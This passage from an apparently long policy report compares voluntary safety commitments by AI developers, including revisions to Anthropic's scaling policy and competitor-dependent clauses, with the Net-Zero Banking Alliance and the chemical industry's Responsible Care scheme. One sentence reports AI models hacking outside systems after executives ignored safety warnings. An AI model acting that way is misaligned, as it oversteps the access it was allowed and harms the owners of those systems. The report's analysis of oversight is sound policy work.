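Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when safety conflicts with speed. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, objected to relying so heavily on self-policing and pointed out that accidents will have worse consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues also noted that the companies were already taking some of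 the promised steps or had promised them before. If so, the accord may change less than its four layers suggest, and even if all six companies comply, it will be hard to tell whether the accord was the cause, as with the 2023 pledge.

On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The example supports the critics, since an internal team is of limited use if executives can ignore it. The accord partly addresses this by having both the team and the auditor report to independent directors. Whether that works will depend on how much the directors understand and whether they are willing to delay a profitable release.

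The accord may also make a law less likely. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, modest voluntary action reduced support for strict regulation most when a whole industry took part, and Zuckerberg described the accord as one "that the whole industry could come to". It probably has little effect on Trump, because he already opposed legislation. It could matter more to undecided members of Congress, especially if all six companies meet the easy December deadlines and can cite that as proof that self-policing works.

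## Company safety frameworks and the promise to pause

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a joint pledge that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, required each signatory to write its own safety framework. No company can rewrite the pledge alone, but each can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, so how much the pledge requires depends on documents that the signatories control.

### The Seoul commitments

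Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later. They included Chinese, South Korean and Emirati developers as well as the large American ones. Each promised to publish a framework by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds.

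The companies promised to pause, but each chose its own thresholds. Suppose a company promises to stop development if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and later changes "a novice" to "a trained biologist working alone". A model that would have required a pause under the old text may no longer require one. The company would still be a signatory, so there would be no withdrawal to report.

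The pledge has 20 signatories and no penalty for missing its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before the Paris summit or as it opened. xAI released only a draft, which covered unspecified future models, and said it would finish within three months. It missed that date too, and published the final version in August 2025. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu had published nothing by the deadline. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, twelve companies had frameworks by early 2026.

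In 2025, researchers led by Lily Stelling scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%, so the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. But one of the most common gaps concerned the central promise made in Seoul, as companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Most of the changes that Zhu traced weakened the frameworks, so they are probably weaker now than when they first appeared.

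### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. More capable models needed a higher level, with stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause a model's development and deployment if the model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready.

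The first version had a narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. According to Williams and Freund, the second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate the risk.

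The wider exception covered a fairly ordinary situation, in which a competitor is equally advanced and less careful. But it appeared in a footnote, and many people still believed the promise to pause was binding. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

Anthropic also made smaller changes and recorded them publicly. In 2024 it reported that it had completed one round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves those safeguards had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of outside users. Both explanations are reasonable, but each change also made the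 policy easier to comply with at about the time compliance had become difficult.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that language and separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

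| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate | Removed, except for promises to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Protection against chemical and biological misuse | ASL-3 safeguards | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by governments | Promised for more capable models | Now a recommendation to the industry |
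| Argument that automated AI research is safe | Required at a set threshold | Now a recommendation to the industry |
| Staff reports of violations and a yearly outside check of procedures | Included | Kept |
| Risk Reports | None | Added, every three to six months |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Added, with public goals that are not binding |
| Outside review of Risk Reports | None | Added, but compulsory only in narrow cases |

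Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the rewrite made no existing model less safe. The rewrite affected expensive future safeguards. In the cost model, Anthropic kept the commitments whose cost of complying, m, was known and affordable, and withdrew those whose cost was large or unknown.

In the new Risk Reports, which cover models it uses internally as well as those it sells, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it goes ahead partly because competitors' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusion.

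Anthropic's safety roadmap is a useful test of whether companies carry out non-binding goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic had promised an automated method of finding flaws in its protections against biological and chemical weapons that would work as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The company chose the goal and judged the result itself, but the goal had a date and a measurable target, unlike the White House pledges of 2023.

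### The threshold that kept moving

The policy has changed four more times since February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. Some of the changes strengthened oversight. Version 3.2 lets the trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers, and version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a Risk Report. But version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to give the unredacted report to only 200 or more employees, where it previously had to go to everyone with ordinary clearance.

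It is harder to tell whether other changes made the policy stricter. Version 3.0 set a threshold for AI that could significantly help a team make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, AI meets the threshold only if it could replace one of the world's few leading specialists, but the weapon need only be about as bad as COVID-19. The first change makes the threshold harder to reach, and the second makes it easier.

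Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research changed the most. Until February, the next threshold was a model that could do all the work of one of the company's entry-level researchers. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework replaced the threshold with a higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

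In version 3.4's example, better hardware and better methods each normally give a threefold improvement in a year, so together they give a ninefold improvement (3 × 3). Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which would be an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). The threshold also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the increase and that the trend seem likely to lead to still faster progress. It would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept the overall pace constant.

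Anthropic reached the new threshold within nine months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company telling investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". After such a finding, the old policy would have required Anthropic to show that its safeguards were adequate, pause, or publicly invoke the exception for careless competitors. The new policy requires it to carry out its own plans for security, monitoring and testing, and to report on them.

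Anthropic may also have to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but Anthropic decides whether that condition is met. The "highly capable" category may not even apply yet, since the company says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't meet the threshold by itself.

Outside reviewers have found the judgement difficult. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR used Anthropic's private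 figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times, just under the threshold of 2, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

The public has to take METR's word for all of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR discloses the removal in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry about this subject in particular.

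### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. In its view, if a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). But Anthropic wrote in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise because of a conflict it expected.

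Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the change. The first was that thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Better evidence, such as results from a laboratory trial, took so long to gather that more powerful models were available before the work was finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but found it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act on such uncertain evidence.

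Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly. It had hoped that officials would respond as models crossed dangerous thresholds, but the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone. RAND, an American research organisation, has described its highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

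Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring would have forced it to buy very expensive safeguards or stop work. Suppose a pause would cost 100, and wrongly failing to declare would cost 30 if anyone found out, with a one in three chance that someone would. Staying silent then costs 10 on average, much less than pausing. But if declaring requires only publishing a report and doing work that costs 8, the company does better to declare. The November announcement is consistent with this argument, because Anthropic declared the threshold met before it had clear evidence from existing models. However, the change made the declaration less useful, since it no longer stops any work.

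### Critics of the change, and the case for honesty

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that by dropping the promise, Anthropic broke commitments that many people had relied on when making important decisions. An employee may have joined Anthropic instead of a competitor, or an official may have judged that a law was less urgent, because the company had said it would pause. They can't easily reverse those choices now. This is one reason why withdrawing a promise can do harm, even if the company behaves no worse than it would have if it had never made one.

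Williams and Freund were also mostly negative at first. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been an obvious breach and might have led regulators to intervene. If Anthropic instead admits the danger in a Risk Report and justifies release anyway, that won't cause the same alarm. They add that a real pause would have strongly signaled to governments that the danger was serious.

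They nevertheless came to view the revision more favourably after comparing Anthropic's three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which it believed would have left the lead to less careful companies. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more. They prefer the last option because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think honesty about limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

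This is a good argument if the promise was empty, but a promise that is unlikely to be kept can still have some effect. Even if Anthropic had only a 20% chance of honouring it, safety staff could have cited it in an argument with managers, and a breach would have been visible. Anthropic credits the old policy with forcing it to build better protections against biological misuse. A wish to be honest also doesn't explain why Anthropic replaced so much at once. Williams and Freund suggest several firm promises that it could have kept, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals, or a board vote before it deploys any model above a certain capability.

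### What the change cost Anthropic

Anthropic faced no obvious legal consequences for rewriting the policy. Laws in California and the EU require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, but Anthropic meets those requirements through a separate compliance document. It could therefore change its voluntary promises without changing what it had told regulators it would do.

The damage to Anthropic's reputation is harder to measure. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November 2026, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe laboratory. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company. But these critics mainly objected to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build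 more capable successors, and might have protested even if Anthropic had kept its old policy.

Recruitment may matter more. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many employees joined because of some responsible practice, and that competitors copied the practice once candidates gave it as their reason. If he is right, a company that abandons a popular practice should lose some recruits. Nobody has published figures showing whether Anthropic lost any.

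On 30 November, nine months after dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic announced a pause. Nolan reports that it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the release. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he might extend the delay in January if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security. The company is also moving more than 100 people from building models to protecting them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had earlier concluded from the company's October share prospectus that it would not slow down alone.

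Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't see a short delay as a disaster. A promise to pause for up to six weeks might therefore have been fairly easy to keep. The old promise had no time limit and could have meant stopping for years while the company waited for safeguards that nobody knew how to build.

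The delay also shows how pausing differs from promising to pause. Anthropic chose when to start, what to fix and how to decide whether it has done enough. If it resumes in January, outsiders will have no published standard by which to judge that decision. Amodei also proposed that every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. That is at most a quarter of the wait he proposed for the industry, which gives some idea of how much caution the company thinks it can exercise alone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes much of the proposed legislation but calls Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate".

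### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made some of their promises depend on what other companies do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

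Google DeepMind's clause, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, is shorter and looser. The company presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The clause doesn't require the company to announce when it is using it, or to remain more careful than the least careful developer. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that any company could slow down alone without regulation.

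Under Anthropic's old clause, as under OpenAI's, the company started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 reversed this, so Anthropic now starts with weaker promises and strengthens them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. The two designs differ most when nobody knows what competitors are doing.

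| What Anthropic knows about competitors | Old clause | Version 3.0, if Anthropic has no clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| They have strong safeguards | Keeps strong safeguards | Must match them, and delay if necessary |
| It can't tell | Keeps strong safeguards | Follows its own plans only |
| They have weak safeguards | May lower its own | Follows its own plans only |

The middle row probably describes the usual situation, because companies keep much of their security secret. The promise to match applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If there are five such competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of providing such evidence, all five will provide it only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). One secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from this promise, though Anthropic also makes a weaker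 promise to make "a significant effort" to copy any single competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar.

### How a conditional promise can hold or unravel

A clause of this kind can make a group of promises more stable, because a company that breaks its own promise loses the benefit of the others'. Suppose two companies, A and B, each earn 8 a month if both keep an expensive safeguard. If only one drops it, that company earns 10 and the other earns 2. If both drop it, they earn 5 each. If A has promised to keep its safeguard whatever happens, B can earn 10 instead of 8 by dropping its own. But if A will drop its safeguard as soon as it discovers that B has done so, B can expect to earn 10 only for a short period, and 5 after that.

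How well the clause works depends on how quickly A finds out that B has dropped the safeguard. B earns 96 over a year by keeping it. If A would notice after three months, B would earn only 3 × 10 + 9 × 5 = 75 by dropping it, so B keeps it. If A would take nine months, B would earn 9 × 10 + 3 × 5 = 105, so B drops it. The clause deters B only if A would notice within about seven months. A would probably notice a missing report that soon, but probably not poor security of model weights.

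The same clause can also undo the promises. If A wrongly believes that B has dropped the safeguard, A drops its own, and B then has a good reason to follow. Both end up earning 5 although neither wanted to cheat. A company outside the group can also trigger this. If three developers have safeguards of strength 10 and an outsider releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards of strength 4, a clause like OpenAI's could let all three fall to just above 4. The least careful developer, even one that never promised anything, then determines how careful the others have to be. This leads to a cascade faster than lost reputation does, because each company has announced in advance that it may lower its safeguards if others do.

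OpenAI's conditions should slow such a fall. A company that must confirm the facts and announce its decision can't lower its safeguards on a rumour, and the announcement gives officials and competitors time to object. Google DeepMind's looser wording gives less protection. An outside evaluator with access to several companies could help even more, by telling each whether the others are keeping their safeguards without revealing how those safeguards work. METR already has some of that access at Anthropic. But a clause that depends on competitors' safeguards requires evidence that the companies can share with one another, and so far Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence METR considered most important because competitors might learn from it.

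## The Net-Zero Banking Alliance: how departures spread

AI developers have weakened their promises, but they haven't yet left a shared code one after another, the way large banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. The alliance, a voluntary climate pact backed by the United Nations, started in April 2021 with 43 banks and grew to more than 140. It closed in October 2025, ten months after its first big American member left.

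### What members promised

Each bank's chief executive signed a commitment to align the greenhouse gas emissions from its lending and investments with net zero by 2050. These emissions come mostly from the companies the bank finances, such as steelmakers and power companies. UNEP FI, the UN finance initiative that convened the alliance, gave new members 18 months to set 2030 targets for the most polluting parts of their business, and 36 months to extend those targets to most of nine sectors, including coal, transport, and oil and gas. Members also had to publish their emissions every year and, within a year of setting targets, a plan for meeting them.

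A bank that missed a deadline could ask for an extension, generally of no more than 12 months, and the alliance's website then listed it as "awaiting targets". If it missed the new deadline, the steering group could label it "inactive" for up to six months and then remove it from the list, according to UNEP FI. A bank could therefore spend three years in the alliance without valid targets (18 months before the first deadline, a 12-month extension and six months inactive), and at least one probably did. KCB, a Kenyan bank, owed its first targets in September 2022, and UNEP FI's list of members still showed it as awaiting targets two years later. But only three of the 146 banks on that list had this label, so few were officially late.

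This procedure covered setting targets, but it was much less clear what would happen to a bank that set them and then kept lending as before. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) pointed out in *Business as Usual* that banks reported their own progress and that outsiders had limited ability to check it.

### The sequence of departures

In 2022, some American banks threatened to leave the alliance over legal risks and strict targets for phasing out fossil fuels. GLS, a founding member, left in 2023 because it found the alliance too lax, according to The Japan Times (2024).

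The main wave of departures began on 6 December 2024, when Goldman Sachs left, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley soon followed (BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*). JPMorgan was the last of the six largest US banks to leave, on 7 January 2025. Four big Canadian banks announced on 17 January that they were leaving (Balu, 2025, in *Canada*). Scotiabank left soon after, and Royal Bank of Canada followed on 31 January (Bloomberg Law's *RBC Quits Climate Group as Canadian Banks Follow Wall Street*, 2025). Macquarie of Australia left in February and four Japanese institutions in March.

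| Date | Event | Members |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Launch | 43 |
| July 2021 | Early growth | 53 |
| March 2024 | Members vote for stricter rules | More than 140 |
| October 2024 | Last count before the main wave | 144 |
| 7 January 2025 | Six largest US banks have left | About 138 |
| 31 January 2025 | Six largest Canadian banks have left | About 132 |
| Mid-March 2025 | Japanese exits under way | Roughly 130 |
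| 15 April 2025 | Alliance loosens its rules, and Triodos leaves | More than 120 |
| Early August 2025 | HSBC and Barclays have left, and UBS leaves | 126 |
| 27 August 2025 | Alliance suspends its activities | About 125 |
| 3 October 2025 | Members' vote ends operations | Closed |

The two January figures and the late August figure were calculated by subtraction from the nearest published count. The early figures come from UNEP FI (2021), the March 2025 figure from The Japan Times (2025), and the October 2024 and August 2025 figures from *Barclays joins Wall Street-led exodus from net zero alliance*.

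Membership fell by only an eighth between those last two counts, but the banks that left included most of the biggest lenders in North America and several of the biggest in Japan and Britain. Most members were still listed when the alliance closed.

### Politics, peers and stricter rules

Republican politicians had been warning banks that membership could break the law, and planned to exclude members from state business, according to ESG Today's *Barclays Exits Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025). They argued that banks might be breaching antitrust rules by jointly committing to cut financed emissions. Trump's election made these threats more serious. Leaving seems to have helped some banks, since ESG Dive (2025) reported that they avoided investigations by state attorneys general after their exits and other climate retreats.

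Pressure of this kind adds a loss to the cost model that comes from membership itself, whether or not a company complies. Suppose a bank expects to lose 1 by staying and ignoring its targets, and 4 by leaving, so it stays. If membership now brings a further expected legal and political loss of 5, the bank would lose 6 by staying, so it leaves, even though its promises are no stricter.

The order of departures supports this explanation. Three American banks (Bank of America, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley) and three EU banks (BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank and Santander) joined in April 2021, so all six had roughly the same deadlines. The American banks had left by early January 2025. In September, Aufsatz, Yeterian and Alvarez (2025) wrote in *Net-Zero Banking Alliance* that EU-based banks had not left. This overlooks Triodos, a Dutch bank, but fits the three large EU banks. They suggest that EU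 banks may have stayed because the EU has a legally binding climate target and the European Central Bank presses them to manage climate risks. Weaker American pressure and stronger European law would both keep EU banks in, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

A few small American banks also stayed, at least at first. After the big Canadian banks left, the only remaining North American members were five small banks, three of them in the United States. One was Amalgamated Bank, which had helped build the alliance and presented its climate record as part of its identity. A bank like that had more to lose by leaving and was probably a less attractive political target than JPMorgan.

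American politics explains the summer exits less well. HSBC, Barclays and UBS stayed for six months or more after the Wall Street banks left, and all three mentioned other banks when explaining their exits. HSBC's *Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025) says that it was withdrawing "like many of our global peers", and UBS (2025) used almost the same words. Barclays said that with most global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". These are public statements, and a bank would be unlikely to admit publicly that it feared an American prosecutor. Still, they fit a cascade, in which each exit makes the next one less embarrassing. Barclays' reason also suggests that exits made membership less useful, because fewer large banks remained to work with.

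Share prices provide some independent evidence. Hartanto and colleagues examined 102 listed banks between December 2024 and August 2025 for "abnormal returns", price movements that the wider market doesn't explain. Banks that left saw no meaningful abnormal returns on average, though American ones tended to do better. On several exit dates, however, the shares of banks that remained fell. Investors apparently thought that staying became more damaging as others left. This report's earlier cascade model assumed only that leaving became less damaging, so departures may spread faster than in the model.

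The third possible cause is that the alliance had begun to demand more of its members. In March 2024, they voted to extend their targets to capital markets work (helping clients issue bonds and shares), which matters a great deal to Wall Street. UNEP FI (2024) noted that this work was some banks' largest source of attributable emissions. Detailed transition plans were also coming due. Allison Fajans-Turner of the Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group, said that banks worldwide were "getting cold feet" (Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses*, 2025).

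Banks also had a commercial reason to resist stricter rules. *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*, published by Currency, argues that business mattered more than politics. High energy prices had made oil and gas lucrative, and European banks that sharply cut their lending to fossil fuel companies lost that business to other lenders. Major banks' loans to oil and gas companies reached $869 billion in 2024, a three-year high.

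But stricter rules can't easily explain why banks with the same deadlines behaved so differently on the two sides of the Atlantic, or why three large European banks left after the alliance had dropped the rules. Most plausibly, American politics started the departures and the example of other banks spread them. The prospect of expensive obligations probably made membership less worth defending. Such departures didn't require the kind of political pressure that followed Trump's election, since a sister alliance for insurers had already folded in April 2024 after major insurers left, according to Eco-Business' *As NZBA shuts down membership model, Southeast Asian banks reaffirm decarbonisation efforts*.

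### Whether looser rules slowed the exits

On 15 April 2025, the alliance announced that its members had voted to loosen the rules. Setting targets, previously mandatory ("shall"), became only "recommended", and the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C became "well below 2 degrees, striving for 1.5" (Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*). The alliance also dropped the requirement to include capital markets work, due from November 2025, according to Leasing Life's *Net zero banks turn their back on crucial 1.5ºC climate target*. The alliance's chair, who hoped more banks would join, said that 90% of members supported the changes.

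At least 17 large institutions left in the 19 weeks before the announcement. Four more left in the 19 weeks between the announcement and the suspension in August: Triodos, HSBC, Barclays and UBS. Exits would probably have slowed even without the announcement, because most of the banks with the strongest reasons to leave had already gone.

The change also drove out Triodos, which describes itself as a sustainable bank. It left the same day and called the new rules "watered down". A code that loosens its terms to keep reluctant companies can lose the committed ones that gave it a good reputation.

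Looser rules also didn't address the main problem, which was the cost of membership itself. In the example above, membership accounted for 5 of the 6 that staying cost the bank, so abolishing every target would have saved it only 1, and it would still have left. A campaigner quoted by Argus Media complained that some of the biggest members had pressed the alliance to weaken its guidelines and then left anyway. Individual votes were secret, so outsiders can't tell how HSBC, Barclays or UBS voted.

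### Whether membership had changed lending

The alliance's collapse would matter more if membership had changed how banks lend. Sastry and colleagues tested whether it had, using the European Central Bank's credit registry, which records loans by euro-area banks to euro-area companies that owe a bank more than €25,000. The data start in 2018, so they cover the years before and after banks joined. The researchers also used data on the same banks' worldwide lending, because much of their lending to mining and oil companies goes outside the euro area.

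Members were larger than other banks and already lent more to polluting industries, so the study used a triple-difference method instead of simply comparing the two groups. This method compares lending before and after joining, at members and non-members, in sectors that members had targeted and sectors they hadn't. Suppose that after banks join, lending to targeted sectors grows by 2% at members and 3% at other banks, while lending to all other sectors grows by 4% at members and 5% at other banks. Members' lending grows one percentage point more slowly in both cases, so the pledge's estimated effect on lending to targeted sectors is zero.

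The study found no sign that members had cut lending to the sectors they targeted. Its 95% confidence interval ruled out a reduction of more than 2.6%, or more than 4.0% for mining, which here includes oil and gas. Members didn't charge polluters higher interest rates or increase their financing of renewable power projects more than other banks did. Their borrowers were no more likely to set emissions targets, and those in the EU's carbon market did not significantly reduce their verified emissions. But joining substantially improved the banks' sustainability ratings from MSCI, a financial data company.

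Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about loans made jointly by several banks in *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks’ Climate Commitments*. Banks had moved away from high-emission sectors on average, but signatories of climate initiatives had done so no more than others. By contrast, Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024), in *Carbon emissions and the bank lending channel*, found that high-emission companies in their global sample later received less credit if they had borrowed from committed banks. They studied banks' climate commitments more generally. Sastry and colleagues warn that results in this field depend heavily on how researchers define polluters and committed banks.

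The evidence against an effect on lending is strongest for euro-area members, because the credit registry is detailed and the estimates are precise. We can infer little from it about the American banks that left first. It also covers only the early years of pledges with targets for 2030, so lending might have changed later. Most of the banks that left said they would keep their own net-zero goals. If membership hardly changed their lending, leaving may not change it much either, though it does free them from common deadlines and reporting rules.

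### What carries over to AI developers

All six signatories of the White House accord are American, so a political change in Washington would affect all of them at once. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance also had members under other governments, and many of those stayed after the American banks left. A later administration could treat membership of the accord as a liability, as Republicans did with membership of the alliance.

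In a group of six, one exit would also remove a sixth of the accord's signatories, a larger share than the alliance lost in the ten months to August 2025. An AI company could give the same reason for leaving as HSBC and UBS, that the group had helped it develop its own methods and it no longer needed to belong. But six companies can talk to one another and notice doubts early more easily than 144 banks could. Some safety work also helps to sell a model, whereas a bank that refuses a profitable oil loan mostly just loses the income.

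The antitrust problem could be worse for AI. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are particularly hostile to agreements that limit output. The alliance tried to avoid this danger. UNEP FI's *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2024) told each member to use its own judgement to set its targets and stated that the document created no binding obligations. Politicians alleged a breach anyway, and even if they never won in court, an investigation could make membership expensive and take up members' attention.

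AI developers probably run little antitrust risk when they agree on how to test for dangerous abilities or warn one another about a flaw. An agreement to delay releases, or to stop training above some level of capability, is riskier because it limits what rivals offer customers, even if the reason is good. Companies can reduce the risk by making separate promises, as the banks did, but each can then abandon its promise alone. Clauses that depend on competitors' safeguards carry a risk somewhere in between, and an enforcer might suspect a tacit agreement, especially if the companies had discussed the clauses privately.

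A government could remove most of this risk by ordering a delay itself or by passing a law that exempts specified safety agreements. Informal assurances from officials would protect companies less. The large American banks joined the alliance in 2021 under one administration and left as another, with the opposite view of climate policy, prepared to take office.

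## Two industry safety schemes: chemicals and nuclear power

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lasted four and a half years, but the American chemical and nuclear power industries have each run a voluntary safety scheme for more than three decades. Their records show what can happen when most members stay. Each scheme began after an accident that alarmed the public. Researchers have found no sign that the chemical scheme reduced its members' pollution. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, but its effect is harder to measure, and a powerful regulator has always backed it.

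### How Responsible Care began

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry's already poor reputation got worse. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People generally didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived close to a plant.

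Canada's chemical producers started Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, according to *Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian study. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989 and required every member to take part. A company could therefore leave the scheme only by leaving the association.

The American scheme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. Members had to reduce waste and pollution continually, for example, but each decided by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement with a programme to use less office paper.

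Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the association the results, signed by their chief executives. The association said it would expel companies that persistently broke the code, but it never did. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Oversight later became somewhat stricter. Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, explains that companies at first had no deadline for adopting the practices, and only a consultant knew each company's progress. In 1996 the association set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving a board committee the names of companies that were behind. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure. The cost model predicts such exits when an organiser tightens its checks but companies still lose little by leaving.

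Outsiders also had trouble finding out what members did. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about their policies, which the scheme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the required information.

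### Who joined and whether they polluted less

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies, using the toxic release reports that American factories must file every year. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business. The data covered 1987 to 1996, from a few years before the scheme began through its early years.

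Members released more pollution than expected for their size and sector, and they tended to work in more polluting sectors than non-members. They were also larger and better known. The researchers measured how well known companies were by asking business students which names they recognised.

This looks like adverse selection, but the code can't have attracted most of the early members, because they had joined the association before it adopted the code. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, and they too were dirtier than companies that stayed out. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving to avoid being associated with dirty ones.

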